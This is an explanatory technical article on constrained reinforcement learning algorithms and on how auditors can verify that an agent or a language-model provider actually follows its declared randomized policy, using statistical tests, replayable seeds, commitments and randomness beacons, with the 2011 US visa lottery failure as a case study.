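The bonus makes the agent randomize in every state, although an optimal policy with one constraint needs to randomize in at most one. If one action is worth 1 more than another, an agent with $\tau=0.5$ still picks the worse one 12% of the time. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this error but makes the policy more sensitive to the price, so the algorithm has to take smaller steps. In the 10-step example, the step size must be below $0.8\tau$ for the policies to settle.

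In October 2026 Lu and colleagues analysed algorithms that combine this bonus with a small penalty that holds the multiplier down. The two-loop version solves the priced problem almost exactly before every price change. It takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reduce both the reward loss and the violation to about $\varepsilon$. The other version makes only one policy update per price change. One update is enough if the price moves slowly, because the best policy then moves slowly too. This version takes $1/\varepsilon^5$ updates, or $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ if it first solves the problem accurately at the starting price.

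The augmented Lagrangian method from May 2026 penalizes the square of the violation, in addition to the penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, and uses no entropy bonus. This breaks the tie at $\lambda=1$ in the 10-step example, because every policy with an expected cost other than 5 now scores lower. If the squared violation has a weight of 1/2 and the algorithm solves each round exactly, the expected cost goes from 6 to 5.5 to 5.25 and keeps halving its distance to the limit of 5. Each round is harder to solve, because the square of an expected cost is not a sum of per-step costs and the problem is therefore no longer an ordinary MDP. The method takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and $1/\varepsilon^6$ policy updates in total.

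| Method | Policy updates for error $\varepsilon$ | Extra work when the permitted error halves |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian, May 2026 | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 64 times |
| One update per price change, October 2026 | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 32 times |
| The same, with an accurate start | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | about 11 times |
| Two loops, October 2026 | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |

The October rates assume that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare and that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. Unlike the May result and most earlier ones, they do not require every state to be a possible starting state. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), for example, needed that condition for a rate of $1/\varepsilon^6$ with a single constraint. All these rates are for small models where the policy is a table of action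 probabilities, although both 2026 papers extend theirs to a simple class of policies for larger models. Single-policy guarantees still require more updates than lotteries when the algorithm updates the policy only once per change in the Lagrange multipliers, since Chen and colleagues' average needs only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates.

In the two-action test, the October method converged while NPG-PD oscillated. This is weak evidence for the single-update version, because with only one state and the chosen step size, one update exactly solves the problem for the current multiplier. The penalty on the multiplier also leaves a small permanent error, so the second reward settles at about 0.69 instead of 0.7. Tests on two grid worlds with 21 and 25 states are more informative, and there the method converged without oscillating and faster than five others, including the May method. For neural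 networks, the evidence is only empirical so far. The May method's proofs do not cover them, but it performed about as well as established algorithms on simulated robot control.

### Violations that cancel out

The same averaging can hide violations during training, when the agent acts in the world while it learns. Studies often measure the total violation over $K$ episodes by the first of these sums, which Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, call weak regret. Strong regret is the sum on the right:

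$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\;V_c(\pi_k)-d\big\}.$$

In weak regret, an episode with a cost below the limit cancels a violation in another. If the agent runs one episode per round in the 10-step example, weak regret after 1,000 rounds is only 20, because 498 slow episodes offset most of the 502 fast ones. Strong regret is 2,510 because it doesn't allow this offsetting. Weak regret is the right measure if all episodes share one budget, but strong regret is better if each episode affects a different patient.

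Müller and colleagues' *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proved a bound on strong regret for a primal-dual algorithm. According to Kitamura and colleagues, the bound grows like $K^{0.93}$. Halving the guaranteed average violation per episode therefore takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Kitamura and colleagues' own bound grows like $K^{6/7}$, so halving takes 128 times as many. An earlier algorithm based on linear programming needs four times as many, but such methods are hard to use in large models. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual training may be much faster.

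An agent with low strong regret can still violate the limit indefinitely. For example, if it exceeds the limit by 5 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its total violation over $K$ episodes is at most $5\sqrt K$. Kitamura and colleagues rule this out by bounding the number of episodes with an error above each given size. Their algorithm uses an entropy bonus that shrinks during training, so the policies approach the true optimum instead of a slightly distorted one. In a random model with 30 states, its policies converged, while those of simpler versions oscillated or settled away from the optimum.

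Both sums use the expected cost of each episode's policy $\pi_k$, so they also depend on whether $\pi_k$ is the lottery or the policy drawn from it. With the 50/50 lottery in the 10-step example, strong regret is zero if $\pi_k$ is the lottery, but grows by an average of 2.5 per episode if $\pi_k$ is the policy drawn.

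## What an auditor can check before, during and after a run

A guarantee about expected reward or cost holds only if the agent follows the policy lottery or action probabilities its operator declared, so an auditor may want to check that it does. A policy lottery is easier to check from a single run, while per-state randomization often takes fewer episodes to check statistically. Most of this difference disappears if the operator fixes and logs the random numbers in advance.

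### Before deployment

To approve a lottery, an auditor needs the weights and the component policies, and can check the policies one by one. For per-state randomization, the auditor needs a single table of action probabilities. If the transition probabilities are known, the expected cost is easy to compute under both methods. The auditor should not require every component of a lottery to meet the cost limit, because that would remove the lottery's advantage.

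If the transition probabilities are unknown, the auditor has to run tests. With a lottery, the auditor can test each policy directly instead of waiting for the agent to draw it. In the 10-step example, one test each of "always fast" and "always slow" gives costs of 10 and 0, and averaging these with the lottery's weights gives an expected cost of exactly 5. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at every step, the cost of an episode has a variance of 2.5, so the auditor needs 250 test episodes to estimate the expected cost with a standard error of 0.1.

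This advantage shrinks when the transitions are also random. Suppose the auditor tests "always A" and "always B" equally often in the earlier example where action A returns to the same state half the time. The estimate of the lottery's expected cost is then only as precise as one from the same total number of tests of the equivalent stationary policy.

A rule that forbids a particular action in a particular state is equally easy to check under both methods, because the conversion formula gives an action a positive probability in a state only if some component policy takes that action when it visits the state. A rule about a combination of actions can hold under the lottery but fail after conversion. Suppose an agent that passes through two states must never take the risky action in both. Under a 50/50 lottery over (risky, safe) and (safe, risky), the agent always obeys this rule, but under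 the per-state counterpart it breaks the rule in 25% of episodes. An auditor who has approved the two deterministic policies therefore still has to check the converted policy.

### During a run

If the agent logs which policy it drew before the first step, the auditor can look up each state in that policy's table, compare the listed action with the one the agent took, and detect any departure as soon as it happens.

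Even without a record of the draw, two different actions in the same state within an episode refute the claim that the agent is following a lottery over stationary deterministic policies. If the agent in the 10-step example is tossing a fair coin at every step, there is a 99.8% chance that one episode will refute the claim. In larger problems, the agent did not follow the lottery if none of the lottery's policies could have produced its actions in an episode.

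This test requires a log that records the full state the agent observes. If the policy uses the battery level and the log omits it, an agent following one deterministic policy can appear to take two different actions in the same state. The test also fails for component policies that use the step number, because they may choose a different action when they return to a state.

Per-state randomization is harder to refute. An auditor can refute it outright from a single log only if the log contains an action that should have had zero probability. A fair coin produces ten fast steps in a row in only one episode in 1,024, but every other exact sequence of ten actions is just as improbable. The streak is still strong evidence against the coin if the auditor decided beforehand to look for long streaks.

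*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty for decisions by government agencies and companies. If a decision depends on a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100, nobody can show that a decision based on tails was improper, because one honest decision in 100 is based on tails.

A dishonest operator has more freedom with per-state randomization. If one of two policies is drawn at random for each episode and the draw isn't recorded, the operator can secretly choose the policy but then has to follow it for the whole episode. If the agent is supposed to randomize at every step, the operator can choose each action in response to what has happened so far, and an auditor can't prove this from a single log.

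### Over many runs

Suppose the agent should go fast with probability 0.5 but actually does so with probability 0.6, which raises the expected cost in the 10-step example from 5 to 6. An auditor can look at the share of fast choices among $n$ independent draws. If the true probability is $p$, this share has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A test at the 5% significance level raises a false alarm about an honest agent 5% of the time. For large $n$, this means raising the alarm whenever the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5. The auditor also wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of an alarm if the true probability is 0.6. The upper threshold then has to lie 0.84 standard deviations below 0.6, so

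$$0.5+1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{0.25}}{\sqrt n}=0.6-0.84\,\frac{\sqrt{0.24}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$\sqrt n=\frac{1.96\cdot 0.5+0.84\cdot 0.49}{0.1}\approx 13.92,\qquad n\approx 194.$$

A lottery makes one draw per episode, so the auditor needs 194 episodes. An agent that tosses a coin at every step makes ten draws per episode, so 20 episodes are enough. Smaller deviations take many more:

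| True probability of "fast" (declared: 0.5) | Episodes needed, lottery | Episodes needed, toss at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 47 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 194 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 783 | 79 |
| 0.51 | 19,620 | 1,962 |

The auditor has to count policy draws rather than actions. Twenty lottery episodes contain 200 actions but only 20 draws. Treating all 200 actions as independent will make the test wrongly flag a correctly run lottery half the time. Counting actions can also give the wrong average, since the 50/50 lottery between "always A" and "always B" uses A on two thirds of all visits.

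Per-state randomization takes fewer episodes to check here only because the agent visits the state ten times per episode. With one constraint, an optimal policy may randomize in a single state that the agent rarely reaches. If the agent reaches that state in one episode out of ten, and at most once per episode, checking either method takes about 1,940 episodes, unless the log records which policy the lottery drew for each episode.

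An agent can take the right share of fast steps without randomizing. An agent that strictly alternates between fast and slow would pass this test, although anyone could predict its next action. The auditor has to test for such patterns separately.

### A visa lottery that did not randomize

The United States awards 50,000 visas a year by lottery to people from countries that have sent few recent immigrants. The 2012 lottery had almost 15 million applications. Soon after the results went online in May 2011, applicants complained that almost all the winners had applied on the first two days of the 30-day period. The State Department voided the results and held a new draw.

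The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld this decision in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012). The judges explained that a new program was supposed to put the applications in random order, but "it didn't randomize." Instead, it selected them in the order they were stored, which was almost exactly the order of arrival. As a result, 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days. The other 2% won because the database had placed some later applications in gaps on its hard drives.

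The tests before launch could not have caught this error. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), they checked only that each region's limit and the total number of winners were correct. A program that does not randomize can pass both checks. One contractor developed, tested and installed the program without involving the department's independent testing team.

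An auditor could have detected an error this large by checking the application dates of just a few winners. One date would not have been enough, since somebody who applies on the first day can win fairly. But if applications had arrived evenly over the 30 days, a fair lottery would have drawn one winner in 15 from the first two days, and the chance that three randomly chosen winners all came from those days would have been 1 in 3,375.

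### Making coin tosses replayable

Kroll and colleagues point out that software can always replace its random choices with a seed, a short random value from which a fixed formula computes all the other random numbers. Anyone who knows the seed can then repeat the whole calculation.

Giving the auditor the seed used to randomize actions at each state removes most of the policy lottery's advantage within a run. In the 10-step example, the seed in effect draws one of the 1,024 schedules before the episode starts. An auditor with the seed can work out all ten actions and compare them with the log, so a single wrong action refutes the claim. A seed also helps with a policy lottery, because the auditor can check both that the agent drew the right policy and that it followed that policy.

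The operator must also specify in advance which random number belongs to which decision. Kroll and colleagues warn that otherwise an operator who knows the upcoming numbers can reorder the decisions so that favoured cases get favourable numbers. Brandão (2021) likewise states in *Randomness Beacon Applications* that publicly auditable randomness has to come with a precisely specified deterministic process. Computing each number from the seed, the episode number and the step number prevents reordering.

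By replaying a run, an auditor can confirm that the operator used the declared program, but not that the program randomizes correctly. Rerunning the faulty visa program on the same stored applications would presumably have produced the same winners. The auditor still has to check before deployment that different seeds lead to different actions with the right probabilities.

### The secret redraw

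An operator who chooses the seed can also try several and keep the best. Suppose the operator of the 50/50 lottery prefers "always fast" and secretly draws again whenever the result is "always slow". With one redraw, the probability of "always fast" is

$$\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac34,$$

and the expected cost rises from 5 to 7.5. If the preferred policy has weight $w$ and the operator can make up to $g$ draws, the probability becomes $1-(1-w)^g$. The log of each episode still looks perfect, because the agent faithfully follows the policy that the operator kept.

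One hidden redraw raises the expected cost less if the seed determines ten separate coin tosses. An operator who compares two seeds and keeps the one with more fast steps raises it only to 5.88. But the operator can keep trying seeds, and finding one that gives ten fast steps takes 1,024 attempts on average. Kroll and colleagues note that a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes.

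With the same significance level and power as before, an auditor would need about 29 episodes to detect one redraw per episode under the lottery, and about 23 to detect the rise in average cost under the coin tosses.

A cryptographic commitment solves part of the problem. The operator publishes a short code computed from the seed. The code does not reveal the seed but makes it practically impossible to substitute another one later. After the run, the operator discloses the seed and the auditor checks that it matches the code. The operator can still try many seeds before committing to one, or refuse to disclose the seed afterwards. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could punish a refusal and assume the worst.

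An operator can redraw the seed before the commitment unless the seed depends on a value that the operator cannot predict or control. One source of such values is a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes new random values on a fixed schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds, with a time stamp and a digital signature. Each release also contains a code computed from the previous release, so not even NIST can change an old value unnoticed.

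The operator first publishes the policies, their weights and the rule that turns a beacon value into a draw, and names the future beacon release that will decide the draw. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists potential uses such as assigning court cases to judges and choosing officials for financial audits. Public randomness also protects an honest auditor from accusations of hand-picking the sample.

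Users of a beacon have to trust whoever runs it. Kroll and colleagues report that some people distrust NIST's beacon because the agency once standardized a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely created a secret weakness. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing values from several sources. The draft standard for beacons, *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), was still under development in January 2025.

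When an agent has to be unpredictable, its seed cannot come from a public value alone. If a beacon value determined a fare patrol's route, fare evaders could compute the route as soon as the value appeared. The operator can prevent this by committing to a secret number before the beacon value appears, then computing the seed from that number and the beacon value. The operator then cannot steer the draw, and outsiders cannot compute the route until the operator discloses the secret number after the patrol.

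Kroll and colleagues propose a similar design for the visa lottery. The State Department would commit to its software and to all the applications, and part of the seed would come from a public ceremony or from independent organizations. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm, without revealing applicants' identities, that the committed software produced the announced result from the committed applications. It is harder to prove that the department has not added invented applications, and Kroll and colleagues leave that to methods from electronic voting.

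An operator who cannot influence the draw may still be able to abandon it and start again. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) analyses this problem for audits of private datasets. The owner of a dataset commits to its contents, and a later beacon value selects the items the owner must disclose. If the selection is unfavourable, the owner could claim a technical failure and restart. With ten bad items among 1,000 and a sample of 100, the owner escapes detection with probability 0.35 in one attempt, but 0.88 if the owner can hide four more attempts.

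Karamuk and colleagues' remedy is to agree in advance on a name for each audit and on a set of independent servers that register commitments. An honest server accepts only one commitment per name, and the auditor asks all the servers what they have registered. Once the owner has registered a commitment, failing to complete the audit counts as failing it. This rule needs at least one honest server, and it also penalizes owners whose connection really failed. The equivalent for a policy lottery is to number the episodes in advance, allow one draw per number and count any missing episode against the operator.

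### Checking a language model against its seed

Language models randomize at each state on a large scale. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. A customer who receives only the text cannot easily tell whether the provider used the advertised model or a cheaper version.

In Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, the auditor runs the same model on the provider's text, using the same seed. In the common sampling method they study, the seed gives every possible next token a random bonus, and the model picks the token with the highest sum of score and bonus. Let $t$ be the provider's token and $\hat t$ the one the auditor's copy would pick. The auditor measures the gap between them,

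$$\big(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t}\big)-\big(\ell_t+T g_t\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score, $g$ is the random bonus and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. The gap is zero if the tokens match. The auditor does not have to write the text again token by token, because the model can process all of it at once.

When both sides are honest, over 98% of tokens match, but rounding errors in the calculations cause some mismatches. These errors depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles together. Without them, a single mismatch would refute the provider's claim. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. The auditor therefore has to use a statistical check, averaging the gaps over many tokens and comparing the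 result with that of honest runs.

The seed-based test is still powerful. In tests on three models, it needed at most 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly a version whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits each. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For some changes, a test that measures only how probable the text is, without using the seed, needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A provider could also fool that test by adjusting the temperature until the average probability looked right, but this did not work against the seed-based test.

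To use this method, the auditor needs the model's weights and the exact sampling procedure, so customers cannot use it on closed models. For one of the three models, the standard version could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when honest providers used different types of hardware, though the simpler test that ignores the seed did. The auditor needs no seed to check requests that always ask for the most likely token, but a dishonest provider could use the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

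Exact replay is possible if everyone uses the same setup. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs with fixed seeds matched bit for bit across two machines with the same type of graphics processor. A different type of processor changed the model's scores by about one part in ten million. *IMMACULATE* (2026) treats exact replay as infeasible in general and instead has the provider commit to the scores behind every choice. An auditor can then reproduce each choice from those scores, and a cryptographic proof shows how far the scores are from those of the advertised model.

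*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids rounding differences by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, so that the prompt, the weights and the seed determine every token exactly. The provider then supplies a cryptographic proof that covers the whole reply, including the random choices. For a 32-billion-parameter model and a 4,096-token text, computing the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, more than 40 times as long as computing the tokens. The conversion also changes the model slightly, so its most likely next token matches the original model's at only 86.3% of positions.

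The seed in Solberg's system depends on a random number from the customer, so the provider cannot choose it. But the provider could still refuse requests until a customer's number gives a seed it likes, which is the same problem as abandoning a draw. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals, or send their random number only after the provider has agreed to answer.
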